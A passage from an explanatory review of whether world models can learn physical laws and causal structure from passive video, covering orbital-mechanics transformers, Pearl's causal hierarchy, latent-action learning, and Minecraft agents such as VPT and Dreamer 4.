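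Their experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such a model instead learns the distinctions it needs for prediction. They trained a network to predict the next move, then trained it to draw the board. It often drew the wrong board, but that board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Distinguishing between two boards with the same legal moves doesn't help a network predict which moves are legal, so the first stage of training had done little to teach it the difference.

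*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) objects that adapting a model with extra training to test it corrupts the physics it had learned. But a study that skipped this training also failed to find a precise force in ordinary transformers, and identified the reason.

### Why the force was missing

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the coordinates were turned into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the transformer began with no information about which bins were neighbours. After training, it had still learned only roughly how the bins were arranged in space, and without accurate distances it could not compute a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on raw coordinates instead, with some noise added so that small errors would not build up.

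This produced a better predictor, but it was still a Kepler. The model saw up to 100 earlier positions, and a probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse from it almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force only roughly (about 0.9). When Liu and colleagues let the model see only two positions, the results reversed, and the force came out at about 0.999. The reason is visible in a standard approximation for the next position of a planet:

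next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

Δt is the time between observations. Given two positions, the model only has to work out the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Given 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue along it.

The model with the longer memory also predicted better, because noise has less effect on an ellipse fitted to many points. Choosing the model with the lowest prediction error would therefore have meant choosing Kepler's description over Newton's. The fix is also limited, because every sun in this simulation had the same mass. In the simulation by Vafa and colleagues the suns' masses varied, and two positions of a planet aren't enough to determine its sun's mass.

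### Recovering the law of gravitation

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, had already obtained Newton's formula from a neural network. They took the positions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, every 30 minutes for 30 years. The network predicted each body's acceleration, and symbolic regression then turned the part that computed forces into a formula:

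F = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³

The vector **r** has length r, so this is the inverse-square law. The data did not include the masses, so the network estimated them as it learned, with an average error of about 9%. The error fell to 1.6% when the researchers replaced the network's force with the formula and fitted the masses again. The formula also predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from.

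Much of Newton's theory was there from the start:

- Every pair of bodies exerts a force on each other, and the forces on one body add up.
- The two forces in a pair are equal and opposite (Newton's third law).
- A body's acceleration is the total force divided by a fixed number belonging to that body (Newton's second law).
- Only the positions of bodies relative to one another matter, and no direction in space is special. The researchers taught the network the second part by rotating the data at random.
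- Among formulas that fit, a simpler one is better.

The program still had to find the masses and how the force depends on them and on distance. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that it could not have done so without such assumptions. The data also helped because they were much cleaner than a telescope's record. They came from NASA's HORIZONS service, which calculates positions from a gravitational model fitted to astronomers' measurements.

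### Making the law the easiest answer

Neither the transformers nor this network acted on anything, so a lack of interaction can't explain why only some of them found the force. The models differed in whether they could predict well without it. The network of Lemos and colleagues had to express every prediction as forces between pairs of bodies, and the transformer with two positions had too little information to determine an ellipse. The other transformers could predict well in an easier way, without the force.

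The same may be true of the falling ball. In ordinary footage, it is usually a good guess that a falling object will keep falling. This guess fails only at the instant of landing, so a model can do well on average while getting the landing wrong.

Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, make this a general criticism of world models. They argue that training for prediction doesn't require a model to find reusable mechanisms, because it can predict well using a mix of correlations. Their program is given pairs of pictures, before and after a change, and searches for a short sequence of steps, such as "move left, then rotate", that turns the first into the second. The program succeeds if the same steps work on a new picture. Like Lemos and colleagues, they reward short explanations, though their steps are far simpler than anything in natural video.

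Training on 10 million varied solar systems did not rule out the easy guesses for Vafa and colleagues, though LeCun could reply, perhaps correctly, that more varied video would do so without anyone building in assumptions. *World Models* similarly concludes that current video generators have learned regularities that go with physical behaviour, such as objects generally falling, but that nothing in them enforces physical laws.

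Even the right assumptions can't make up for information missing from the data. Lemos and colleagues estimated some masses badly, including those of Mercury and Venus. Neither planet has a moon or pulls noticeably on anything else in the data, so their masses hardly affect the recorded paths. Thirty more years of the same data would not help much. Astronomers got a precise figure for Mercury's mass by sending the Mariner 10 spacecraft past it in 1974 and measuring how the planet's pull changed the spacecraft's path.

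## What observation alone cannot determine

Causal questions can be even harder to settle from passive data than the mass of Mercury. Even unlimited, perfectly accurate data may fit several explanations that imply different outcomes if somebody intervened.

### Two lamps across the street

Suppose a woman looks at the house opposite at nine every evening and notes whether lamp A and lamp B are on. After many years she has found that each lamp is on half the time, and that the two match on 80% of evenings. Both are on 40% of the time, both are off 40% of the time, and each is on alone 10% of the time. At least three kinds of wiring would produce exactly these figures:

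- Lamp A comes on at random on half the evenings. A faulty sensor beside it sets lamp B to match A 80% of the time and to the opposite 20% of the time.
- Lamp B comes on at random, and the faulty sensor sets lamp A.
- A timer in the cellar is on for half the evenings. Lamp A always follows it, and lamp B follows it 80% of the time.

Now suppose she gets a key to the house and switches on one of the lamps herself, which disconnects it from whatever normally controls it.

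| Wiring | Chance that B is on when she sees A on | Chance that B is on if she forces A on | Chance that A is on if she forces B on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drives B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B drives A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Timer drives both | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who only watches A and B would record the same thing whether A drives B, B drives A, or a timer drives both, so watching longer wouldn't help her choose. Forcing A on shows whether A drives B. If A doesn't drive B, she has to force B on as well to tell the other two possibilities apart.

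Her notebook does rule out some answers. A comes on by itself on half of the evenings, and forcing it on then changes nothing. A and B are both on during 40% of all evenings, and A is on without B during 10%. On the other half of the evenings, B might respond to a forced A every time or never, so the chance that B is on after she forces A on must lie between 0.4 and 0.9. Mixtures of the three wirings, and more unusual arrangements, can produce any value in that range.

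### The causal hierarchy

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020) that the lamps are a typical case. They describe a system by a structural causal model, which has one equation for each observed variable and a probability for each combination of hidden background factors. Each equation computes its variable's value from other observed variables and the hidden factors. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant and leaving the other equations unchanged.

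For every such model, another model produces identical observations but different results for at least one intervention. If some variable in the true model affects another, the second model can be like the timer, with one hidden factor that determines everything and no observed variable that affects any other. If no variable in the true model affects another, the second model adds an influence that cancels out in the observations.

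One of their examples shows how an influence can cancel out. Suppose a quarter of patients take a drug and recover, a quarter take it and don't recover, a quarter recover without it, and a quarter neither take it nor recover. Half of those who take the drug recover, and so do half of those who don't, so the drug looks useless, and it may be. But if it would have cured everyone in the last group, giving it to all patients would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters.

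Observation and experiment can even give opposite answers about whether a treatment helps. In another invented case, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet 25% would survive if everybody took it and 40% if nobody did, because doctors prescribe it mostly to the patients it helps.

The causal hierarchy theorem also covers Pearl's top level, the counterfactual questions about single past cases. Experiments almost never determine all the answers to these. There are exceptions, such as models in which one variable exactly copies another, but Bareinboim and colleagues showed that a model picked at random has zero probability of being one. They also warn that the theorem does not rule out learning causes from passive data in general. It applies when someone has only the data, and a few assumptions about how the system works can be enough to answer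 a particular question.

### How many experiments it takes

Finding causal links takes far fewer experiments if the experimenter can set many variables at once. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments it takes to find every causal link among N variables. Randomising one variable at a time takes N − 1 experiments in the worst case, while an experimenter who can randomise any number of them together needs about log₂ N + 1. For 1,000 variables, that is 999 experiments compared with 10.

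A few experiments can test every pair of variables. Eight variables, for example, can be numbered in binary from 000 to 111. One experiment randomises all the variables whose first digit is 1, and two more do the same for the second and third digits. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair there is an experiment that randomises one variable and leaves the other free, which shows whether the randomised one affects the other. All three experiments randomise variable 111, which hides anything that normally affects it. A fourth round with nothing randomised fills this gap.

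Passive observation is therefore part of the most efficient complete design. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related point with two environments that have hidden states. Each action has the same result in both, but an onlooker would record different data. If the woman with the key always set lamp A herself, she would never learn how often it comes on by itself. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) can still treat experiments as the richer source of information, because it counts doing nothing as an experiment.

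Ten experiments are guaranteed to be enough for 1,000 variables only under certain conditions. Each experiment needs enough trials to establish which variables go together. The system must have no feedback loops and no hidden common causes, such as the timer in the cellar. The experiments also require randomising 500 variables at once, which a robot in a kitchen can't do.

These are worst-case numbers, though, and under the same assumptions passive data often reveal some of the causal directions. For example, if A and C are statistically independent but each is associated with B, then both must be causes of B, because A and C would also be associated if B caused either of them.

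### What can make up for not acting

Unlike the notebook, video records the order of events. If lamp A always lit up a second before lamp B, B could not be driving A. But A might not be driving B either, because a timer could be driving both with a short delay on B, just as a barometer falls before a storm without causing it.

Assumptions about mechanisms can also help identify which of two variables is the cause. Suppose a car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, and other factors change the distance by a few metres whatever the speed. Predicting speed from distance then gives larger errors for short distances than for long ones, because a few metres correspond to a larger difference in speed when the car is slow. The errors are unrelated to the input only when distance is predicted from speed, which suggests that speed is the cause.

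*Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) tests this method on pairs such as altitude and temperature, where altitude is obviously the cause. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij and Peters, 2014) tests several such methods on 100 pairs of real variables from 37 datasets. This method was one of the best, finding the right direction for 63% of the pairs, plus or minus 10 percentage points, compared with 50% for guessing. There were too few pairs to be sure that it beats guessing. The method also can't find the direction for the lamps, whose data are perfectly symmetrical, or for a linear relation between two Gaussian variables.

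Natural variation is a third source of help. Predictions based on causes generally keep working when conditions change, while other predictions may fail. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) therefore look for predictions that stay equally accurate across different settings.

Suppose the woman finds another street with the same kind of lamps, but where lamp A is on 70% of the time. If A drives B, then B is still on in 80% of the evenings when A is, but A is now on in 90% of the evenings when B is, up from 80%. If B drives A, then A is still on in 80% of the evenings when B is, but B is now on in 95% of the evenings when A is. So she can tell the two wirings apart without touching a lamp. She can't detect the timer this way, though. If A is on more often only because the second street's timers are, lamp B still matches lamp A 80% of the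 time, just as if A were driving it. To detect the timer, she would need a street where something other than the timer changes how often lamp A is on.

The last kind of help is other people's actions. If a toddler in the house took to switching lamp A on and off at whim, the woman could learn from her window what her key would have taught her, as long as she knew on which evenings the toddler had done it. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, sets out when recorded actions can stand in for one's own:

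p(next state | history, action) = p(next state | history, do(action))

This holds if the recorded history includes everything that influenced the choice of action and the data contain the actions in question for each situation.

If an operator slows a robot because the floor is wet, but the log doesn't record the wet floor, the log can mislead a model that learns from it. Missing information doesn't cause this problem if whoever chose the actions didn't have it either.

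The second requirement fails whenever the actors are so skilled that they all take the same action in a given situation. Drivers approaching a hairpin bend all steer into it, so footage of the bend shows nobody driving straight on. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes how an action-conditioned world model trained on such data can learn to ignore the action, because the current view is enough to predict the next one. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that recorded behaviour does not in general determine the effects of actions, for example when nobody ever took the action. It also constructs a family of environments in which a single well-chosen intervention is enough to find the best policy.

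### What LeJEPA can recover by watching

The discussion so far has assumed that the variables are already known. The woman knows that there are two lamps, but a model given only camera pixels has to identify the lamps before it can work out which one drives the other. Klindt and colleagues proved under what conditions LeJEPA, a method that keeps its representations in an isotropic Gaussian distribution (one spread equally in every direction), can identify the underlying variables.

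In their set-up, the world has hidden variables z, such as the angles of a robot arm's joints, and an unknown process turns them into an image. An encoder turns the image into an equally long list of numbers, h(z). Training uses pairs of images from nearby moments. It pulls the two representations of each pair together while keeping the cloud of all representations round. Each hidden variable follows a bell curve, is independent of the others, and drifts at random:

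z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

Here z and z′ are the values at the two moments, η is fresh Gaussian noise, and ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the old value and the new one. Under these assumptions, the encoder can reach the lowest possible training error only if

h(z) = Qz

where Q is a rotation or a reflection. The encoder has then undone the process that produced the images, except that it may have turned the whole set of variables.

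The proof uses the fact that curved functions are harder to predict than straight ones. Because the cloud has a fixed size, pulling the pairs together is equivalent to making one representation as predictable as possible from the other. Any function of a bell-curve variable is a sum of a straight-line part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The correlations of these parts between the two moments are ρ, ρ² and ρ³, or 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 when ρ = 0.9. An encoder that bends the variables even slightly has some of its variance in the less predictable parts, which raises its training error. The best encoder is therefore linear, and the only linear maps that keep a round cloud round and the same size are rotations and reflections.

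They also proved that among worlds whose variables are independent, keep the same distribution over time and change by added noise, only a Gaussian one guarantees this result. With any other distribution, the most predictable version of a variable is a nonlinear function of it, so the encoder learns a scale that is stretched in some places and squeezed in others. In independent component analysis, an older method for unmixing signals, the Gaussian is instead the one distribution that makes unmixing impossible.

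The theorem is compatible with the causal hierarchy because it assumes that no hidden variable affects another. Under that assumption, LeJEPA can identify the variables, but there are no causal relations among them to discover.

The leftover rotation is harmless for some purposes. It preserves distances, so an agent that plans by getting closer to a goal will choose the same actions with the rotated variables as with the true ones. But suppose an arm has two joints and the encoder has rotated the variables by 45 degrees. One learned variable is then proportional to the sum of the joint angles and the other to their difference, so changing either one alone moves both joints. *DSReg* (2026) points out that such mixtures are a problem for a controller that should move one object or a monitor that should watch one factor. *SplitJEPA* (2026) shows that sufficiently varied data can at least separate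 the block of variables that change between related observations from the block that stays the same.

### The same arm, moved in two ways

Klindt and colleagues tested the theory on images of a simulated arm with a shoulder joint and a wrist joint. They trained the same type of encoder on 100,000 pairs of images from each of two sources. For the random source, they drew the joint angles from a bell curve and let them drift according to the formula. For the goal-directed source, they took the angles from 10,000 recordings of a trained policy steering the arm, and paired frames a fixed number of steps apart.

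R² measures how closely a linear formula connects the true angles to the learned representation. It reached 0.95 with random drift, but total R² never exceeded 0.50 with the goal-directed recordings.

The figure of 0.50 measures how well the angles predict the representation, and it makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is for someone who wants to predict the angles from the representation. In that direction, with frames eight steps apart, R² was 0.80 for the shoulder and 0.78 for the wrist. With frames one step apart, nothing about the wrist could be predicted from the representation, because successive frames were almost identical.

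The recordings also broke several assumptions at once. The angles didn't follow a bell curve, one joint was more predictable than the other, and the shoulder sometimes turned so far that its angle wrapped round. The experiment can't show which of these made the results worse.

Both encoders trained on pictures of the same arm from the same camera, and neither controlled the arm. The quality of what they learned depended on how somebody else had chosen its positions. Klindt and colleagues therefore advise people who collect data for this kind of training to explore in something close to a random walk. Most uploaded video is closer to the goal-directed recordings, since cooks and drivers seldom move at random. More of it would not necessarily help, because the theorem concerns the distribution of the data and already assumes an unlimited amount.

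### When the actions are on record

Klindt and colleagues leave open what happens when the model also receives actions. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. The next state is A times the current state plus B times the action, plus noise, and the model must recover A, B and the hidden variables. It can do so only if different actions are taken in the same state.

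For example, suppose the next state is 0.3 times the current state plus 0.5 times the action, and the policy always picks an action equal to the state. In the data, the next state is then always 0.8 times the current one. A model that ignores the action and multiplies the state by 0.8 fits these data as well as the true model does, but its predictions will be wrong whenever the action differs from the state.

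A little randomness in the policy makes it possible in principle to learn the effects of actions from observation, but in practice the errors can still be large. Let σ² be the share of the action's variance that doesn't depend on the state. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can have a small error on the policy's own actions and an error 1/σ² times as large on freely chosen ones, which is 100 times as large at σ = 0.1. They constructed this worst case, and training needn't produce it, but their simulations showed the same trend. With σ = 0, predictions were accurate for the policy's own actions and badly wrong for others, and agents that planned with the model missed their targets.

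Acting therefore does not guarantee good data. A robot that always does what it already thinks best collects σ = 0 data from its own experience, which is one reason reinforcement learners usually explore. A model that only watches could learn more about the effects of actions from a record of someone else's fumbling, because the variety of the actions matters at least as much as who takes them.

Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, used a variety of actions to remove the rotation as well. Unlike Klindt and colleagues, they let the hidden variables affect one another over time. Each variable depends on some of the variables a moment earlier, the action, and its own noise. They assume that an image fully determines the hidden state and that the model knows which action was taken. If there are d variables and at least 2d + 1 actions with sufficiently different effects, the best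 possible model learns a number for each true variable that depends on that variable alone, though the order and scale may differ. For an arm with two joints, that means at least five such actions.

This is because each variable responds to the set of actions with its own pattern, and a number that mixes shoulder and wrist would have a pattern that doesn't fit any single variable. The proof describes each variable's response by the slope and curvature of its log-probability, which gives 2d quantities for d variables. It uses only each action's difference from a baseline action, so it needs 2d + 1 actions in total. If the noise is Gaussian, the curvature changes only when an action changes how variable the outcome is, so actions that only shift a joint by different amounts don't meet the condition. Some actions must also change how precise the result is, for example by moving the joint faster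 or slower.

In simulations, recovery was measured as the average correlation between each true variable and the learned number that matched it best. This average rose from 0.86 with five different actions to 0.96 with fifty. Recovery was worse when actions changed only the average outcome or only its variability, as the theory predicts.

They also compared their method with two existing ones in four simulated control tasks, and it recovered the separate variables better in all four. In one task, an existing method kept almost all the information about the state (a flexible decoder could reconstruct it with an R² of 0.989) but mixed the variables together, so it scored only 0.485 for recovering them separately.

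Despite the paper's title, the learner in this theorem needs a list of actions that somebody took and the images that followed, but it doesn't have to act itself. The theorem also requires each image to determine the state, which camera images usually don't do, for example when a ball is hidden behind a sofa. When Liu, Huang and Shi removed some of the observed data, so that an image no longer determined the state, the recovery score fell from 0.96 to 0.53.

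The variables were also easier to find than the causal links between them. The recovery score for the variables was about 0.96, but the learned map of which variable affects which scored only about 0.70, where 1 is perfect. Most of the links in the map were real, but it missed a fair number. The whole result also depends on the list of actions, which ordinary video tends to lack, as *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* notes.

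## Inferring actions from videos that do not record them

A video of someone playing a computer game shows the character turn, jump and swing an axe, but not which keys the player pressed. The proofs that a model can learn the effects of actions assume that it has a record of the actions taken. A developer who wants to use ordinary video therefore has to recover the actions. One method is to record the actions for a small amount of video and train a model to infer them for the rest. Another is to train a model to create its own codes for the changes between frames.

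### Guessing the keys

Zhu points out that recorded play can teach a model three different predictions, all drawn from the same joint distribution of actions and observations:

- **Policy:** p(action | what has happened so far)
- **Forward dynamics model:** p(next frame | what has happened so far, action)
- **Inverse dynamics model:** p(action | the frames before and after it)

An inverse dynamics model infers an action from the frames before and after it, which is usually easier than predicting the action from the earlier frames alone. Suppose a player comes to a fork in a tunnel. The earlier frames don't show which way the player will go, because that depends on what the player wants. But if the next frames show the view swinging to the left, the mouse must have moved left.

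Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used this idea in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* to train a program to play Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and make tools from them.

1. Contractors played the game while software recorded their keypresses and mouse movements.
2. The researchers trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of these recordings. On recordings it had not seen, it got 90.6% of the keypresses right and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movement.
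3. They searched the web for Minecraft videos and found about 270,000 hours. They then filtered out segments with logos, players' faces or the wrong version of the game, which left about 70,000 hours.
4. The inverse dynamics model labelled these 70,000 hours with its guesses.
5. The researchers trained a policy with half a billion parameters to imitate the players, by predicting each guessed action from the earlier frames alone.

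The inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as a policy trained on the same recordings. It also didn't need all 1,962 hours. In a smaller experiment, policies trained on the actions it inferred improved as its training data grew to about 100 hours of recorded play, but hardly at all beyond that. Baker and colleagues estimated that the recordings they needed cost about $2,000, whereas recording 70,000 hours of play would have cost millions.

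The policy learned to chop down trees and turn the wood into planks. It also made crafting tables, which players need to make most tools, but only 0.19 per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. With further imitation training on recordings of contractors building a house, it learned to make stone tools.

Minecraft suits this method well because the players in the web videos used the same controls as the contractors, and a given key does the same thing for everyone. A cooking video has no keypresses to infer, and even if a model works out how the cook's hands moved, those movements still have to be retargeted to a robot's body.

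Inferred action labels can also mislead a model trained on them. If a player presses a key and nothing happens, the frames look the same as if the player had done nothing, so the inverse dynamics model may miss the attempt. A world model trained on its labels would get too few examples of failed actions. Labels don't remove confounding either. If a player turns to face a zombie after hearing it groan, then in a video without sound, turning seems to make zombies appear.

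### Inventing the actions

A latent action is an action-like variable that a model infers from video without any recorded actions. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, explain the method through LAPO (Latent Action Policies), a 2023 system on which several later ones build. It trains two networks together:

z = I(oₜ, oₜ₊₁)

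ôₜ₊₁ = F(oₜ, z)

minimise ‖ ôₜ₊₁ − oₜ₊₁ ‖²

The inverse network I takes two successive frames, oₜ and oₜ₊₁, and summarises them in a code z. The forward network F predicts the later frame from only the earlier frame and z. If z could hold a whole picture, the inverse network could copy the later frame into it, and neither network would learn anything about actions. LAPO therefore restricts how much z can hold by rounding it to entries in a limited list. F already gets the scenery from the earlier frame, so the most useful thing to put in z is what changed.

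For example, a game character might be able to stand still, step left, step right or jump, while nothing else on the screen moves. With four codes, the prediction error is lowest when each move has its own code. The numbering is arbitrary, so code 3 might mean "left". The developer then trains a policy to predict the codes in all the videos, and uses a few recordings that include the real actions to learn which code goes with which button.

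The method spread quickly. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes Genie, a Google system from 2024 that extracts latent actions from unlabelled video and lets people use them to steer the worlds it generates. AdaWorld, from 2025, uses latent actions to pretrain a world model so that the model can adapt to new settings more easily. Developers have also pretrained robot controllers on latent actions from videos of people handling objects.

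*Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) distinguishes models of what happens from models of what an agent can make happen, and places latent actions in the second group. Because passive video alone doesn't determine what other actions would lead to, the paper recommends testing such models by substituting other actions and checking the predicted results, rather than by how well they continue a video.

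### When the background moves

The code z captures whatever best explains the change between two frames, which may not be an action. If someone lifts a cup in front of a window while a bus drives past outside, the bus changes far more pixels than the cup, so z may encode the bus's motion instead of the lift.

Nikulin and colleagues tested this with four simulated bodies, including a running cheetah and a walking humanoid. In the harder version of each task, a video played behind the body, the camera shook and the body changed colour. They had 5,000 recordings per task. Because they knew the true actions, they could measure how accurately a linear formula recovered them from the codes.

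LAPO's codes were poor even against a plain background. Not rounding them improved them greatly in that setting but barely helped when the scene contained distractions. Nikulin and colleagues suspect that a tight bottleneck is harmful in such scenes because a small code will describe the background if the background explains the change between frames more easily than the action does.

Their modified version, LAOM, improved the accuracy of the codes eightfold by this measure, with four changes:

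- It infers the action from frames up to ten steps apart, instead of only from neighbouring ones.
- It predicts a representation of the later frame instead of its pixels.
- It shifts, rotates and distorts the training images at random.
- Its code has 8,192 numbers instead of 128.

The larger code mostly abandons the original idea of a bottleneck. Without labels, a model can't tell the body's movements from the background's, so the researchers let the code describe as much as possible and then used labels to pick out the actions. They found no sign that the inverse network was simply copying the later frame.

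Even so, agents trained on the improved codes did only slightly better than agents that imitated the few labelled recordings and ignored the rest. Using the labels earlier, while the model was learning its codes, helped much more. With true actions available for about 2.5% of the data, the resulting agent scored 44% as high as one that imitated the full dataset with every action labelled. The other methods had the same labels but used them differently. All the scores are optimistic, because the researchers tuned the latent-action methods against the true actions, which a developer working with web video wouldn't have.

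### A grid of mazes

*Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Saran and colleagues, 2024) proves that in some environments, no method can learn a compact representation from video alone. For example, a screen might show a grid of identical mazes, with a figure walking around in each. The player controls one figure, and the others move by themselves. Nobody can tell from a video of the screen which figure the player controls.

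Suppose a video shows a three-by-three grid of mazes, and the player controls the figure in only one of them. Anyone holding the controls could find the player's maze by pressing a key and seeing which figure moves. A model with recorded actions could also identify it, and then ignore the other mazes. A model with only the video has to keep track of all nine, because any of them could be the player's. If each figure can stand in ten places, ten categories are enough to describe the player's maze, but describing the whole grid takes 10⁹, or a billion.

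The theorem covers a representation that sorts frames into at most L categories. A model learns it from video, the developer freezes it, and an agent then practises while seeing only the categories. If

L ≤ 2^(1/(4ε) − 1)

then there is an environment in which the agent's expected reward ends up more than ε below the best possible. More video doesn't help, and neither does more practice. For ε = 0.01, the limit is about 17 million categories. The same environment is easy to learn with actions, because the amount of experience needed grows only polynomially with the number of states, actions and steps. The developer could allow a billion categories instead, but then the agent would have to learn what to do in each of them. This is how learning from video can take exponentially more data than learning from recordings with actions.

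Video may still be useful for learning to act, despite the theorem. V-JEPA 2 keeps a long list of numbers for every patch of a clip, so its representation is far from compact in this sense. A model like this can keep all the mazes and use later data with actions to identify the right one, which is roughly what LeCun proposes. But the bound does apply to latent actions, as Misra and colleagues note, because a code may capture the other figures' moves.

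They also prove that a model that predicts future frames can recover the underlying states from a reasonable amount of video when nothing in the world moves independently of the agent, even if each frame contains random noise. The video has to cover every situation the agent could reach, the people in it must not base their actions on the noise, and different states have to lead to different futures. Video may also be enough when the agent's own movements are the best guide to what the next frame will look like. Turning changes the whole picture in a three-dimensional game seen through the player's eyes, so Minecraft suits latent actions well, much better than a busy kitchen filmed by a fixed camera.

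Their experiments agree with the theory. In a small navigation game, they drew coloured diamonds that drifted across the picture whatever the agent did. Agents that used representations from frame prediction still learned, but they did worse as the diamonds grew larger or more numerous. A method trained to classify whether one frame follows from another failed completely, probably because the diamonds alone were enough to make that classification. ACRO, which is trained to predict recorded actions from pairs of frames, performed best on every task. The diamonds contain no information about the action, so representing them does not help ACRO predict it.

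### A hundred hours of actions

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) measured how many recorded actions a model needs, using Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4. They trained its world model on the 2,541 hours of contractor play that OpenAI had released with VPT, but hid the actions in most of it. Where an action was hidden, the model received a placeholder and had to allow for everything the player might have done.

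They then gave each model the actions from recordings it had not seen and compared its predictions with the real frames, using one measure that compares pixels and another that compares visual structure. On their scale, a model trained without any actions scores 0% and a model trained with all of them scores 100%.

| Recorded actions in training | Pixel measure | Structure measure |
|---|---|---|
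| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |
| Only from Minecraft's main world, tested in its two other worlds | 76% | 80% |

The last row is the most interesting. Minecraft has an underworld of lava and red blocks and another world of yellow blocks and black towers. The model had watched video of both but had never seen an action recorded in either. It learned what they look like from the video and applied what it had learned about the controls in the main world.

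This is good evidence for LeCun's claim that a model can learn mostly from video and then needs only a little data with actions. But it is an easy test of the claim, because all the video came from contractors playing one game with one set of controls, and the predictions covered 16 frames, less than a second of play. Web video of many people doing many things would be a harder test.

### Three routes to a diamond

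To find a diamond in Minecraft, a player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone, make a stone pickaxe, smelt iron, make an iron pickaxe, and dig deep underground. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Three systems have found diamonds after learning from quite different data.

VPT learned from video and then by trial and error. Trial and error alone made almost no progress, because collecting a single log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, and a program that randomly attacks half the time would manage this about once in a billion billion attempts. When Baker and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a policy trained on web video, the policy got as far as mining iron ore and making furnaces. When they first gave the policy extra training on videos of the early game, it found diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute games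 and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The figures for human players were 15% and 12%. During reinforcement learning, the researchers penalised the policy for drifting too far from what it had learned from video. Without this penalty, it forgot skills needed later in the game before it could use them.

DreamerV3, an earlier system, learned only from its own play. It trains an action-conditioned world model on its experience and improves its policy on the sequences that the model predicts (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*). All ten of its training runs found diamonds, but a run counts as a success if it finds a diamond even once. By the end of training, DreamerV3 found a diamond in 0.4% of games (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*). Most of its performance came from learning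 to reconstruct what it saw, rather than from predicting rewards.

Dreamer 4 learned only from recorded play, this time with all the actions available. It trained a world model on the recordings, then learned to imitate the players and to predict when they reached a goal such as making a pickaxe. Finally, it practised inside the world model instead of the real game, trying its own actions from moments in the recordings. In 1,000 test games of an hour each, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%.

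| | VPT | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play recorded with actions | 1,962 hours | none | 2,541 hours |
| Web video used | 70,000 hours | none | none |
| Its own play | 194,000 hours | 1,400 hours | none |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | 25 simplified actions | Mouse and keyboard |
| Length of a game | 10 minutes | up to 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Games with a diamond | almost 20% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

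The success rates don't show which kind of data is best, since almost everything else differs too. DreamerV3 could craft an item with a single action, and the researchers made blocks break faster because an untrained agent would never hold the button down long enough by chance. It also received a list of what it was carrying, while VPT and Dreamer 4 saw only the screen. Dreamer 4 had six times as long as VPT to find a diamond. People also specified steps toward the diamond for all three systems, by giving Dreamer 4 a sequence of goals and by rewarding VPT and DreamerV3 for intermediate items.

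Video alone can't account for VPT's high rate, because VPT also played about 140 times as much as DreamerV3 and used far more computing power. Its results do show that learning from video first let it succeed by trial and error, using game controls with which trial and error alone failed. DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 reached similar rates from similar amounts of play, DreamerV3 by acting and Dreamer 4 by learning from people's recorded actions, but the figures are too imprecise and the tests too different to rank them.

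Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap also compared several agents that learned without playing, all in hour-long games with a mouse and keyboard. Before reinforcement learning, VPT's policy made sticks in 53% of games but rarely got further. They say that Dreamer 4 beat it with a hundredth of the data, but they are counting all 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI found. OpenAI used only 70,000 of those hours, about 28 times as much data as Dreamer 4 used.

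A newer imitation agent trained directly on the contractors' actions also beat VPT's policy. This complicates OpenAI's finding that such recordings are more useful for training an inverse dynamics model than a policy. The newer agent used a better training method and trained on the most relevant parts of the recordings, so a few thousand hours of recorded actions may be more useful than OpenAI's experiments suggested.

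An agent that used the world model's representations to imitate players did better than one built on Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on far more data, including images. Practice inside the world model improved the agent further, with the largest gains on the items that are hardest to get.

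## Controlling robots after training mostly on video

In Minecraft, Dreamer 4 learned what the controls do from about a hundred hours of recorded actions. A robot arm is harder to control because its gripper can miss a cup, tip it over or drop it. The main test of LeCun's proposal on real robots is V-JEPA 2-AC (short for "action-conditioned"). Assran and colleagues took the encoder that V-JEPA 2 had learned from a million hours of video and trained a new predictor for it on less than 62 hours of robot video with recorded actions.

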